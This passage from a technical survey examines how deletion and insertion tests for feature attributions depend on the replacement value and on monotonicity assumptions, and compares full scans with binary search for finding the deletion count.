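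The second proof is missing a minus sign. Adding positive noise to a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the area is smallest when the gradient ranking is reversed. The result would hold as stated if the noise were subtracted. With either sign, the best order depends on $w_i x_i$ for one replacement and on $w_i$ alone for the other, so the two tests contradict each other even on a model we fully understand.

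### Eleven replacements on ImageNet

Picard and colleagues tested how much the choice of replacement matters by running deletion and insertion tests on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, with ImageNet photographs. They used 14,000 explanations and 11 replacements: zero, a random colour, two kinds of noise, the dataset's mean and median colours, the image's own mean colour, shuffling over the whole image or within a small area, and two ways of scrambling the image's frequency components. The ranking of attribution methods in the deletion test varied widely between replacements. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a different type of network, with 9 replacements and 6,000 explanations.

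The insertion test gave a much steadier order on ResNet-50, but this was because it mostly rewarded methods that quickly brought the image back to normal. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each masked image was by its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far from the training data, while most of the deletion score came from images close to it. This makes low deletion counts more trustworthy, because they involve only lightly masked inputs. If a ranking needs 60% of the pixels masked, however, its count depends on how the model handles images very unlike its training data.

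They also used the drop in the network's logits to measure how much information each replacement removed. None of the standard replacements both removed information well and kept the images close to the training data. The more information a replacement removed, the further it moved the images from that data. For most replacements, the network also confidently predicted a class for an image made entirely of that replacement, so these images were not neutral.

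Picard and colleagues compute a separate replacement for each network. They search for an image that sets every activation in the second-to-last layer to zero, so the logits depend only on the last layer's constant terms. To make the image look more like a photograph, the search changes the phases of its frequency components but keeps their strengths at the dataset average. The images differed greatly among the nine networks they tried. On ResNet-50, the computed image removed information more effectively than the standard replacements while staying closer to the training data. The search is not guaranteed to find the best image, and it requires access to the network's internals.

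### Rebuilding the masked region

Zhu and colleagues use a generated fill-in but try to stop it from restoring the evidence. Their method, FUD, starts by filling the masked pixels with noise. A diffusion model, which is trained to turn noise into realistic images, then changes the image $x$ in small steps along

$$\nabla_x \log p(x) - \nabla_x \log p(y \mid x).$$

The first term makes the image more realistic. The second lowers the tested classifier's probability for the original class $y$, so that the fill-in does not add evidence for $y$. This second term takes effect only once the image is close to realistic ones, because the classifier's gradient is unreliable on noise. After each step, the program resets the visible pixels to their original values.

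FUD masks the least important features first and gives a high score if the output stays high, so it does not produce a deletion count. Zhu and colleagues tested it with 11 attribution methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They measured realism by how well a detector could separate masked images from unmasked ones, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. On ResNet-50, the detector scored 0.90 for standard insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 for FUD. It scored nearly as low, 0.71, for ROAD, an older method that interpolates from neighbouring pixels and adds noise.

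The choice also changed the ranking of the attribution methods. Since FUD keeps the top features, the insertion test is the fairest one to compare it with. ISA ranked first of 11 methods on insertion but tenth under FUD, while BIG rose from fifth to first.

It is less clear whether FUD removes enough information. Zhu and colleagues report a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 25.2 decibels as evidence of quality, against 10.5 for ordinary masking. This ratio measures how closely an image matches the original, so a fill-in that restored the masked features would also score well. The second term has the opposite risk, because following a classifier's gradient is also a way to make adversarial inputs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the term could amplify adversarial effects if only the unimportant features were kept. FUD is also slow, taking about 4 seconds per image at the 100 diffusion steps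 they used, whereas setting pixels to zero takes almost no time.

### A score for the replacement itself

Blücher and colleagues score replacements without using any attribution. They divide the image into $n$ superpixels, mask them in random order and record the probability of the originally predicted class. The reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS, is the average over random orders $\pi$:

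$$\text{R-OMS} = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=0}^{n} F_\pi(k)\right],$$

where $F_\pi$ is the deletion curve for the order $\pi$. This is the area under the curve of a random ranking, divided by $n$. In the four-feature model it is 0.75.

A high score means that the model still recognises the original class on heavily masked images, which Blücher and colleagues take as a sign that the replacement is reliable. The score does not measure whether the replacement removed the masked features. A fill-in that restored every pixel perfectly would get the highest score and make the deletion test useless. The diffusion fill-in, which scored highest, does have some independent support. On a vision transformer, which can leave out masked patches, its results closely matched those of leaving them out.

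The choice of replacement affected R-OMS more than any other choice, typically changing it by 0.19. The typical change was 0.07 for the number of superpixels, 0.06 for the model and 0.04 for the shape of the superpixels. A replacement that suits one model may not suit another. Of two ResNet-50 networks, the one trained with more heavily altered images kept recognising photographs that were largely covered in the mean colour.

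Blücher and colleagues then ranked attribution methods on 100 photographs under 40 setups, which combined five replacements, four numbers of superpixels and two models. Masking the highest-ranked superpixels first produced 17 different orders of the methods, and masking the lowest-ranked first produced 23. In one comparison of three methods, Integrated Gradients came first with training patches and last with the diffusion fill-in. When R-OMS was high, the orders from masking the highest-ranked superpixels first agreed with each other. When it was low, random rankings outperformed established methods. At a low R-OMS, the output collapses whatever one masks, so a good ranking has little room to do better.

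Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, subtracts the area for top-down masking from the area for bottom-up masking. If neither curve rises, this is the average difference between the two deletion counts over all thresholds, divided by $n$. With this measure, the 40 setups ranked the methods in only 7 orders, which differed only in the positions of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 replacements and found that the order still depended on the replacement. They suspect the earlier test lacked replacements that remove much information.

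An attribution method also has a higher symmetric gain when the test replaces masked features in the same way the method does. When the test used interpolation, Shapley values scored 0.47 if they were computed with interpolation and 0.40 if they were computed with the mean colour. Both scores were higher than the 0.35 of the best method that needs no masking.

### Retraining on masked data

Another approach is to change the model so that masked inputs are no longer unusual. ROAR ("remove and retrain") computes attributions for the whole dataset, masks the top-ranked features in every input and trains a new model on the result. The lower the new model's accuracy, the better the attribution. Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019 and found that many popular attribution methods did no better than random rankings.

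Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, object that retraining tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. In the film review with "dull" and "tedious", if the original model used only "dull", an attribution that ranks it first is correct. But a model retrained without "dull" can learn to use "tedious" and stay accurate, which makes the attribution look wrong. Madsen and colleagues add that retraining takes a lot of compute and leaks the correct label, since the attributions depend on the label and the pattern of masked words can reveal it. A deletion count needs especially large amounts of compute, because every point on the curve would require its own model.

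Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, defend retraining but change how it works. They attribute much of ROAR's poor results to negative scores. Suppose a classifier gives "kite" and "eagle" the same logit, and then a wing raises the logit of "kite" by 1 and that of "eagle" by 2. The probability of "kite" falls from 0.5 to 0.27, so the wing gets a negative score for "kite" even though it is evidence for a kite. Masking the highest-scored features first leaves the wing in place, and the retrained model learns to use it.

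Cai and colleagues' solution is to keep the top-ranked features, mask the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy means a better attribution. To stay closer to the original model, they also propose retraining only its last layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training rounds, this is 100 times as fast as full retraining. In tests on three small image datasets with 90% of the features masked, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients all scored worse than random under ROAR. Integrated Gradients scored best under every version that kept the top features, as Cai and colleagues had expected from theory.

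That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The replacement in the test was also the reference input for Integrated Gradients, and such a match can favour a method, as the linear model example shows. Freezing the layers partly answers the objection about a different model, but the frozen layers still receive inputs unlike their training data. The new test also measures whether the top features are sufficient, whereas a deletion count measures how many of them must be removed.

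### Fine-tuning a model to accept masks

Madsen and colleagues avoid retraining for each test by including masked text when they fine-tune a language model for a task. They leave half of the examples in each batch intact and mask a random share of the words, from 0% to 100%, in the other half. The model then works on any masked text, so the tester can compute every point of a deletion curve with the same model that users will rely on.

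Madsen and colleagues tested fine-tuning with masks on 16 datasets, using RoBERTa, a language model pretrained to fill in masked words. Accuracy on intact text did not fall, although training took up to about twice as long. On fully masked texts, a sensible model should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class, which RoBERTa did only when fine-tuned with masks. They also compared the model's internal activations on masked texts with those on a masked validation set. Only fine-tuning with masks passed this test consistently, except on fully masked texts in a few datasets. They attribute those failures to the test, which had few fully masked examples for comparison.

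One-at-a-time masking should also benefit, because the model has now been trained on similar masked inputs. On a set of film reviews, it beat random rankings by 16.6 points when it ignored the sign of the scores, while the gradient beat them by 12.2. With the sign included, its lead over random rankings grew to 51.6 points. These tests recompute the ranking after every masking step, so the figures do not directly apply to deletion counts for a fixed ranking.

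The method does not help with a model already in use that was not trained this way. It also does not transfer directly to models that generate text from left to right, since most of them have no mask token. Madsen and colleagues suggest adding one in further training, or telling the model in the prompt that some of the text is redacted.

### Choosing and reporting a replacement

Since the replacement can change which method wins, the tester should choose it before seeing any results. Otherwise, as Blücher and colleagues point out, the tester could pick the setup that favours a preferred method. For a model fine-tuned for masking, the natural replacement is its mask token. For other models, the tester can first check a replacement by running the model on several fully masked inputs. If the model confidently predicts a class, the replacement is evidence for that class.

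The tester should then repeat the whole comparison with a second replacement that has a different weakness. For images, mean colour and interpolation make a good pair, because mean colour tends to create strange images and interpolation tends to leave information behind. For text, the tester could use the mask token and blocked attention. At least one of the two replacements should differ from the reference values built into the attribution methods. Both runs should include a random ranking as a control.

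The counts will usually differ between the two runs, and averaging them would hide the disagreement. The report should instead check whether both runs rank the methods in the same order. Six methods form 15 pairs, so it should state how many pairs keep their order and name those that do not. If two methods swap places, the test has not shown that either is better.

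## Checking the monotonicity assumptions

With any replacement value, the deletion curve may fall below the threshold and then rise back above it. The deletion count is then ambiguous, and the faster methods of finding it can give wrong results. Three assumptions would each rule out some of these problems. Researchers tend to call all three "monotonicity", although they concern different things and can fail separately.

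### What each assumption permits

On a monotone curve, masking the next feature in the ranking never raises the output, so $F(k+1) \le F(k)$ for every $k$. This assumption concerns one ranking of one input. Under it, the output crosses the threshold only once, so if the output is still above the threshold at $k = 40$, the count must be more than 40. Binary search relies on this inference, and so does interpreting the area under the curve as an average of counts.

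The monotone set condition concerns all sets of features at one threshold. Write $h(S)$ for the output after masking the set $S$. The condition is that

$$h(S) \le \tau F(0) \ \text{ and } \ S \subseteq T \quad \text{imply} \quad h(T) \le \tau F(0).$$

Under this condition, adding features to a masking set always gives another masking set. Masking features in the order of any ranking produces a growing series of sets, so every curve crosses the threshold only once, even if it fluctuates while above or below it. The condition also makes it easy to check that a masking set is irreducible. Suppose that masking ten features is enough, and that unmasking any one of them lifts the output back above the threshold. Then no smaller subset can be a masking set, because adding features to it would produce one of the nine-feature sets that failed. Ten model evaluations are therefore enough, whereas without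 the condition one would have to try all 1,022 smaller non-empty subsets.

Let $B_n$ be the $n$ features whose joint masking lowers the output most. The best sets are nested if $B_n$ always lies inside $B_{n+1}$. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, introduce this property as monotonicity, but for the features kept rather than those masked. If it holds, one ranking is the best at every size. It starts with $B_1$, then adds the feature that is new in $B_2$, and so on. No other ranking has a lower deletion count at any threshold, or a smaller area. Møller and colleagues use the property to justify Ra-NEM, a method that trains a network to produce rankings with the best possible area. Without the property, a ranking can have the best area and still miss the best set at some sizes.

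### Additive models

In an additive model each feature contributes a fixed amount $c_i$, whatever the others do, so that

$$h(S) = F(0) - \sum_{i \in S} c_i.$$

If no contribution is negative, masking more features never raises the output, so the curve is monotone for every ranking and the set condition holds at every threshold. The best set of $n$ features consists of those with the $n$ largest contributions, so the best sets are also nested. All of this remains true if the output is passed through an increasing function, because the order of the outputs stays the same. It therefore also holds for logistic regression, which turns an additive score into a probability, if no contribution is negative. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* proves that for any increasing function of an additive model, ordering the features by Shapley value gives the best area.

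One negative contribution can make the curve non-monotone and violate the set condition. For example, a model with a constant of 0.5 and contributions of 0.5, 0.3 and −0.3 gives the intact input a score of 1. Masking from the largest contribution down gives outputs of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.5. At a threshold of 0.4, the first two features form a masking set, but all three together do not. The best sets are still nested, because the order of the contributions determines them regardless of sign.

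Møller and colleagues note that additivity implies nested best sets, but they describe an additive attribution as one in which a linear combination approximates the output, and an approximation does not guarantee nesting. Suppose there are three features, and masking either of the first two alone lowers the output by 0.30, while masking the third alone lowers it by 0.31. Masking the first two together lowers it by 0.62, and masking any other pair lowers it by 0.61. An additive model that gives every feature 0.305 is never off by more than 0.01 on these sets, yet the best single feature is the third and the best pair is the first and second. The loss from starting with the third feature is also small, since the resulting pair is only 0.01 short of the best.

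The loss can also be large. In the four-feature model, A and B are redundant, and either one alone is enough to keep 0.6 of the output. Masking never raises this output, so every curve is monotone and the set condition holds. But the best single feature to mask is C, while the best pair is A and B. Masking A and B lowers the output by 0.6, compared with 0.25 for masking C with either A or B. This is why neither of the two rankings compared earlier won at every threshold. The order A, B, C, D has the smallest area, but it is the wrong choice when only one feature may be masked.

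The same model passes the test when the question is which features to keep. The best sets to keep are A, then A and C, then A, C and D, where A and B are interchangeable. Møller and colleagues state that their result covers both deletion and insertion, but their deletion formula masks features from the bottom of the ranking up, which is the same as keeping the top features. The result does not extend to masking from the top down.

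*Don't be fooled* (2023) describes a similar failure for the features that best predict an outcome. In its example, the best single feature is $x_3$ but the best pair is $x_1$ and $x_2$, so no list of scores can put the most predictive $k$ features on top for every $k$. The paper therefore warns against calling the top-scoring features "the most predictive".

| Model | Monotone curve | Monotone set condition | Nested best sets |
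|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, no negative contributions | Holds | Holds | Hold |
| Additive, some negative contributions | Can fail | Can fail | Hold |
| Four-feature model | Holds | Holds | Fail |

### Why curves rise

*Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* splits the effect of masking into parts that show exactly when a curve rises. For a single feature, $\Delta_i$ is the change in the output from masking it alone. For a pair, $\Delta_{ij}$ is the change from masking both, minus the two separate changes, and larger sets follow the same pattern. Each part takes effect only when the last member of its set is masked. Number the features by rank, and the step from $k-1$ to $k$ is

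$$F(k) - F(k-1) = \sum_{u \subseteq \{1,\dots,k\},\ k \in u} \Delta_u.$$

The curve rises wherever this sum is positive.

The simplest cause of a rise in the curve is a feature that lowers the output, for which $\Delta_i$ is positive. Ranking by signed score puts such features last, so the curve falls first and rises at the end. If features are ranked by absolute score, the rise can come early.

Interactions between features can make the curve rise even if masking each feature on its own lowers the output. Suppose a classifier gives the phrase "not bad" a probability of 0.8 of being positive. Masking "not" lowers the probability to 0.1, masking "bad" lowers it to 0.3, and masking both lowers it to 0.5. If "not" is masked first, masking "bad" then raises the output by 0.4, which is the sum of $-0.5$ for masking "bad" alone and $+0.9$ for the interaction. If a masking set must bring the probability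 below 0.5, the word "not" is a masking set by itself, but the two words together aren't.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a counterexample to the set condition from inside a network. The paper concerns the search for circuits, small groups of a network's internal parts that reproduce its behaviour when everything else is masked. In the example, three parts each carry the value $x$, which lies between 0 and 1, and the output is the first minus the second plus the third. At $x = 1$ the output is 1. Setting the first part to zero lowers the output to 0, and setting the second to zero as well brings it back to 1. Removing any one part changes the output, so a search that tries single removals keeps all three, although the third alone reproduces the output.

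The replacement value can also cause a rise unrelated to the original input, as when a generated fill-in adds snow to the husky photograph. This rise may disappear with a different replacement, but a rise caused by a feature that counts against the output should persist under any replacement that removes the feature's information.

### A curve with two crossings

Consider a model with eight features whose outputs, in the order of some ranking, are as follows:

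| Features masked | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Half of the original output is 0.45. The curve first reaches it at $k = 3$, so the first crossing is 3. It then rises above 0.45, stays there until $k = 6$, and does not rise above 0.45 again, so the lasting crossing is 6. The same curve therefore supports both the claim that three of the eight features are enough and the claim that it takes six.

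The deletion count uses the first crossing because the top three features are a masking set, whatever happens when the fourth is also masked. The first crossing is therefore an upper limit on the size of the smallest masking set, and the tightest one this ranking provides. The lasting crossing is more cautious. It is the better figure if the dip at $k = 3$ might be an artifact of the replacement, or if the user wants to know when the evidence for the output is permanently gone. Binary search may skip the first crossing on a curve like this one, as the next section shows.

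The ambiguity exists only when the threshold is an output from 0.41 up to 0.52, or a fraction between about 0.46 and 0.58. At a fraction of 0.4, both crossings are at 6, so the rise makes no difference. Small conventions can also change the result. If the tester rescales the curve so that the fully masked input counts as zero, the halfway point moves from 0.45 to 0.475 and the lasting crossing drops from 6 to 5.

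A single curve like this refutes the monotone set condition at one half, because the top three features form a masking set and the top four do not. A curve without rises would not prove that the condition holds, because it passes through only 9 of the 256 possible sets.

### Regression

Non-monotone curves seem to be more common in regression, where a model predicts a quantity such as a price. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* replaces the features of one data point, one by one, with those of a reference point, which can be another real observation. It reports that the path between the predictions for the two points can be much less monotone than in image classification. Usually neither prediction is near zero, and the two may be almost equal, so the curve can easily overshoot the halfway point in both directions.

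The paper measures the signed area between the curve and the straight line joining its ends, so it needs no feature count or threshold. In the deletion test, the area is positive where the curve runs below the line. This measure still separates good rankings from bad ones when curves rise. For 391 houses in Bangalore, with prices in units of ten million rupees, the mean deletion area was 0.42 for both Kernel SHAP (a way of estimating Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients, −0.02 for random orders and −0.10 for the plain gradient.

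The paper also proves that random orders have an average area of zero if the model has no interactions. An average far from zero is therefore a sign of interactions, although interactions of opposite sign can cancel. In a second experiment, a model predicted a mass from 16 measurements of electron collisions at CERN. With 2,000 pairs of collisions matched at random, random orders had a mean deletion area of −3.8 (standard error 0.3). When each collision was matched to a similar one, the mean was −0.27 (standard error 0.18). Interactions apparently mattered more along the longer paths between randomly matched collisions.

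Those paths also run through physically impossible events. Only 8 of the 16 measurements are independent. For example, the momentum across the beam follows from its two components by Pythagoras' theorem, so replacing one component alone makes the measurements inconsistent. In the most extreme of the random pairs, the area in the insertion test was above 150 GeV, against an average of about 30 GeV for Kernel SHAP. The paper traces this to an extraordinary response of the model to artificial events between the two real ones. Both attribution methods had correctly identified the features that caused this response, so their rankings were faithful to behaviour that the model shows only on impossible inputs.

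Even when all three assumptions hold, Shapley values may not give the best ranking. In an example adapted from the same paper, the intact output is 4.5, and masking feature 1, 2 or 3 alone lowers it by 3, 2 or 1 respectively. These effects add up when features are masked together, except that masking 1 and 2 lowers the output by 3.5 instead of 5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1, so the Shapley ranking is 1, 2, 3 and its curve is 4.5, 1.5, 1, 0. The order 1, 3, 2 gives 4.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0, which is the lowest possible output for each number of masked features. At a threshold fraction of 0.2, the Shapley ranking has a count of 3 and the better ranking has a count of 2.

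### Taking the running minimum

One repair is to edit the curve after measuring it. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, score attributions for models that reason about images and text. They mask image patches and question words in up to 20 groups, record the average likelihood of the tokens in the original response, and rescale the result so that it runs from 1 to 0. To enforce the expected direction, they then replace each value with the lowest value so far:

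$$r_k = \min_{j \le k} G(j).$$

On the eight-feature curve, without the rescaling, taking the running minimum changes the outputs at $k = 4$ and $k = 5$ to 0.41. The count at one half is still 3, because the running minimum always reaches a given level at the same $k$ where the original curve first does. The method therefore chooses the first crossing without justifying that choice, and it hides any later crossings that made the count ambiguous.

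The repair is more of a problem for the area. Here the area falls only from 4.14 to 3.97, but it falls more for unstable curves. Suppose that one ranking gives the curve 1, 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9, 0 and another gives 1, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0. The areas are 4.0 and 3.2, so the second ranking is better. After the repair, the first has an area of 2.8 and scores better because of a single dip. Applying the repair to all attribution methods does not fix this, since some may produce bumpier curves than others. Random replacement values make the problem worse, because the running minimum keeps low values that occur by chance.

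The opposite repair replaces each value $F(k)$ with the highest value from $k$ onward, $\max_{j \ge k} F(j)$. The resulting curve's crossing is the lasting crossing of the original curve. Computing both versions requires no further model evaluations, and the gap between them shows where the count is uncertain.

### Conditions that are monotone by construction

The other repair redefines masking so that each feature can take any value in a range that includes its original value, instead of one replacement value. A set of features is then a masking set if some choice of values within these ranges lowers the output to the threshold. This definition satisfies the monotone set condition for any model. If changing three features is enough, changing those three and a fourth is too, because the fourth can keep its original value. For the same reason, the lowest output reachable by changing the top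 $k$ features never rises as $k$ grows.

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) gives the equivalent definition for classifiers. A contrastive reason is a set of features for which some new values change the predicted class. A sufficient reason is a set of features for which fixing their values preserves the class, whatever values the other features take. A set is a contrastive reason exactly when the features outside it are not a sufficient reason.

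Hadad and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. They call a circuit faithful if its output stays within a tolerance of the full network's output for every input in one range and every replacement drawn from another. Their Proposition 5 states that adding parts to a faithful circuit keeps it faithful under two conditions:

- The range of inputs lies inside the range from which the replacements come.
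- Combining some values from one replacement with other values from another always gives a replacement that is also allowed.

The reasoning is short. Adding a part to the circuit fixes that part at its original value. By the two conditions, this value was already among the replacements that the smaller circuit had to withstand, in combination with all the others. The larger circuit therefore faces a subset of the same cases. (The printed proof has a gap, because its last step pools outputs from different inputs, but the argument works if one compares them input by input.)

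Masking with zero fails the first condition unless the original value is zero. This failure is how the three-part example above could break the rule. The second condition holds automatically for input features that each have their own interval. It is much harder to satisfy for the internal parts of a network, because later activations depend on earlier ones and many combinations of activations never occur.

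However, the guarantee changes the question, because a masking set now needs only one damaging choice of values, and searching for that choice means searching for an adversarial input. With a wide range, changing a few pixels may be enough to fool a classifier that does not otherwise depend on them. Requiring every choice in the range to lower the output would not solve this, because the range includes the original values, which leave the output unchanged.

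A natural compromise is to draw the replacement values at random and require that they change the class with at least a set probability. But Bassan and colleagues point out that this breaks monotonicity for single inputs. Take a classifier with two binary features that predicts class 1 except when the first is 0 and the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), replacing the first feature with a random bit changes the class half the time, but replacing both features with random bits changes it only a quarter of the time.

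They prove that monotonicity returns if one averages over all inputs, so the more features one replaces, the less the remaining ones reveal about the class on average. In this example, the averages are a quarter for the first feature and three eighths for both. The theorem is of little help for deletion counts, because it applies to masking the same features in every input, and an attribution ranks features differently for each input.

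Verifying a whole range of replacements is also slow. Hadad and colleagues did so with a program that computes guaranteed bounds on a network's output, and compared the resulting circuits with ones found by masking with zeros or means. On four image tasks with networks small enough for such programs, the verified search took between 3 and 90 minutes per circuit on average, while the ordinary searches took less than a second. Depending on the task, only 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros and 33% to 63% of those found with means stayed within the tolerance over the whole range. The verified circuits all did, by design, and were about the same size as the others.

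A method can also do without the assumption. *Less is More* (2025), which explains image classifiers by selecting small sets of regions, explicitly does not require its objective to be monotone. Such a method can still find good sets, but the fact that one set works does not guarantee that a larger one will.

### A cheap check

The simplest check for an ordinary deletion test with one replacement value is to measure how often the curves rise. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods for explanations, lists three earlier papers that check whether perturbation curves behave monotonically. A coarse grid reduces the number of model evaluations. With the 20 groups that Yuan and colleagues use, each input takes 21 evaluations, so 100 inputs take 2,100. Full curves for 1,000 features would take about 100,000 for the same 100 inputs.

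For each input, the tester should record the largest rise as a share of the original output:

$$R = \max_{j < k} \frac{F(k) - F(j)}{F(0)}.$$

This is 0.12 for the eight-feature curve, and 0 or less for one that always falls. If the replacement values are random, the tester should first evaluate a few masked inputs several times each with fresh draws, and ignore rises no larger than the spread in the results for the same input. The tester should look for rises before averaging the curves, because averaging can hide them. For example, the curves 1, 0.3, 0.6, 0 and 1, 0.6, 0.3, 0 average to 1, 0.45, 0.45, 0, which never rises, even though the first curve rises from 0.3 to 0.6.

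A coarse grid can miss rises, but any rise it shows is real. On the eight-feature curve, evaluating every even $k$ gives 0.90, 0.62, 0.52, 0.30 and 0.05, which shows no rise. Evaluating the odd ones gives 0.80, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12, which reveals part of the rise. Shifting the grid by a random amount for each input therefore helps. If none of 100 randomly chosen inputs shows a rise, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of all inputs would show one on such a grid.

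The tester can probe the set condition beyond a single ranking by taking a masking set, masking a few more features at random, and checking whether the output rises back above the threshold. It is harder to check that the best sets are nested, but the tester can refute this by finding that the best pair does not contain the best single feature. For 100 superpixels, testing every single feature and every pair takes 5,050 evaluations per input.

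The report should give the share of inputs on which the curve rises, the median and largest values of $R$ among them, and the share on which the curve climbs back over the threshold. The last share matters most for the count. If it is more than a few per cent, the tester should report both the first and the lasting crossing.

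## Finding the count along a fixed ranking: full scan or binary search

After choosing a ranking, a replacement value and a threshold, the tester only has to find the count. Let $T = \tau F(0)$ be the output that masking must reach. Computing $T$ takes one evaluation of the intact input, which can be reused for every ranking of that input, so the evaluation totals below exclude it. Every other value $F(k)$ takes one model evaluation. If the replacement values are random, the tester should draw them once per input and reuse them. Otherwise $F(k)$ changes between evaluations, and there is no fixed curve to search.

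### Scanning from the top of the ranking

A full scan evaluates every $k$:

```
for k = 1 to d:
    record F(k)
return the smallest k with F(k) ≤ T, or "no count"
```

A full scan takes $d$ evaluations regardless of the count. It gives the tester the whole curve, including the first and lasting crossings, the area under the curve, and the count at every other threshold.

A tester who wants only the count at one threshold can stop at the first crossing:

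```
for k = 1 to d:
    if F(k) ≤ T: return k
return "no count"
```

The loop then takes $K$ evaluations, where $K$ is the count, or $d$ evaluations if there is no count. The answer is correct on any curve because the loop checks every smaller $k$ first. The same loop finds the flip count if it stops when the predicted class changes. Gevaert and colleagues give its complexity as linear in the number of features.

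A scan in steps of $s$ features is cheaper but finds only a multiple of $s$. The tester can recover the exact value by going back into the last step and halving it repeatedly:

```
low = 0
while low < d:
    high = min(low + s, d)
    if F(high) ≤ T: return halve(low, high)
    low = high
return "none found"
```

The procedure `halve` appears below. On a monotone curve, the total is at most $\lceil K/s \rceil + \lceil \log_2 s \rceil$ evaluations, where the brackets mean rounding up. The result is also exact on any other curve that stays at or below the threshold for at least $s$ steps after first reaching it, because any $s$ consecutive values of $k$ include a multiple of $s$ and the scan therefore cannot skip that stretch. The scan can miss a shorter dip.

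### Halving and doubling

Binary search keeps two values of $k$, one where the output is above the threshold and one where it is not, and repeatedly tests the middle:

```
halve(low, high):
    while high − low > 1:
        mid = (low + high) / 2, rounded down
        if F(mid) ≤ T: high = mid
        else: low = mid
    return high

binary search:
    if F(d) > T: return "none found"
    return halve(0, d)
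```

Binary search takes at most $\lceil \log_2 d \rceil$ evaluations, and checking the fully masked input takes one more. With the rescaled curve $G$, the tester needs $F(d)$ anyway, and the check always succeeds because $G$ ends at 0. With the flip count, the check can fail because a classifier may give the fully masked input the same class as the original.

The fifth procedure doubles $k$ until the output reaches the threshold, then halves the last interval:

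```
low = 0, high = 1
while F(high) > T:
    if high = d: return "none found"
    low = high
    high = min(2 × high, d)
return halve(low, high)
```

On a monotone curve with a count of at least 2, this takes at most $2\lceil \log_2 K \rceil$ evaluations. For a count of 10, it tests 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, then 12, 10 and 9.

The next table gives the computation needed for a 224 × 224 image (50,176 pixels), a common size for classifiers. It assumes a monotone curve and steps of 224 pixels in the coarse scan. Where the computation varies slightly with the position of the count, the table gives the maximum.

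| Procedure | Count of 10 | Count of 1,000 | Count of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full scan | 50,176 | 50,176 | 50,176 |
| Scan to the first crossing | 10 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Coarse scan, then halving | 9 | 13 | 98 |
| Binary search, with end check | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Doubling, then halving | 8 | 20 | 30 |

Doubling works well for low counts, which a good ranking should produce. It also stays closer to the original input, because it always masks fewer than $2K$ features. Binary search starts by masking half of all the features, so its most consequential comparison uses an input far from the training data, where the model's output is least meaningful.

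### What binary search guarantees on any curve

Suppose only that the output starts above the threshold and ends at or below it, so that $F(0) > T$ and $F(d) \le T$. Then binary search returns some $k$ with

$$F(k-1) > T \ge F(k).$$

The proof relies on two inequalities, $F(\text{low}) > T$ and $F(\text{high}) \le T$, which both hold at the start. If the output at the midpoint is at or below the threshold, the midpoint becomes the new high end; otherwise it becomes the new low end. Both inequalities therefore still hold after each step. The midpoint lies strictly between the ends, so the interval keeps shrinking until the ends are neighbours. Then $\text{low} = k-1$ and $\text{high} = k$, which gives the result.

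The argument does not assume monotonicity, so it holds even if the curve rises and falls repeatedly. But it proves only that the output crosses the threshold between $k-1$ and $k$, which may not be the first crossing. The result $k$ is never below the first crossing, because $F(k) \le T$, and never above the lasting crossing, because $F(k-1) > T$. On a monotone curve the two crossings coincide, so the result is the count.

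On the eight-feature curve from the previous section, the threshold at one half is 0.45. Binary search first tests $k = 4$, where the output is 0.52, and discards everything up to 4. It then tests 6, where the output is 0.30, and 5, where it is 0.47, and returns 6. The scan that stops at the first crossing tests 1, 2 and 3, where the outputs are 0.80, 0.62 and 0.41, and returns 3. Both take three evaluations, or four for binary search counting the end check, so here the scan gives the right answer with no extra evaluations. Doubling tests 1, 2, 4 and 8, which skips the dip at 3, then tests 6 and 5 and also returns 6.

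Binary search generally saves evaluations only when the count is well above $\log_2 d$. The two methods need about the same number of evaluations when the count is about 16 for 50,176 pixels, about 8 for a text of 200 tokens, and about 5 for an input divided into 20 groups. For short texts and superpixels, the saving is seldom worth the risk of finding a wrong crossing.

If the fully masked input is still above the threshold, binary search cannot start, but a count may still exist. For example, with a threshold of one half, a scan of the curve 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 would find a count of 2. The tester should therefore report "none found" in this case, and "no count" only after a complete scan has found none.

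### Quasi-minimal sets

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) study sets with the same kind of guarantee in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They prove that many versions of the problem of finding a small circuit inside a neural network are computationally intractable. They also define a more modest goal, the quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's behaviour and contains one known breaking point, a part whose removal destroys that behaviour. The circuit may also contain any number of superfluous parts, which the search does not identify.

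Hadad and colleagues write out the binary search for such a circuit. The search removes parts in a fixed order, and the number of checks it needs grows logarithmically with the number of parts, rather than linearly as it does when trying the parts one by one.

Masking the top $k$ features that binary search returns brings the output down to the threshold $T$. Feature $k$ is a breaking point, because unmasking it alone raises the output back to $F(k-1)$, which is above $T$. This doesn't show whether the other $k-1$ features are needed. On the eight-feature curve, the sixth feature is a breaking point of the top six, even though masking only the top three is enough.

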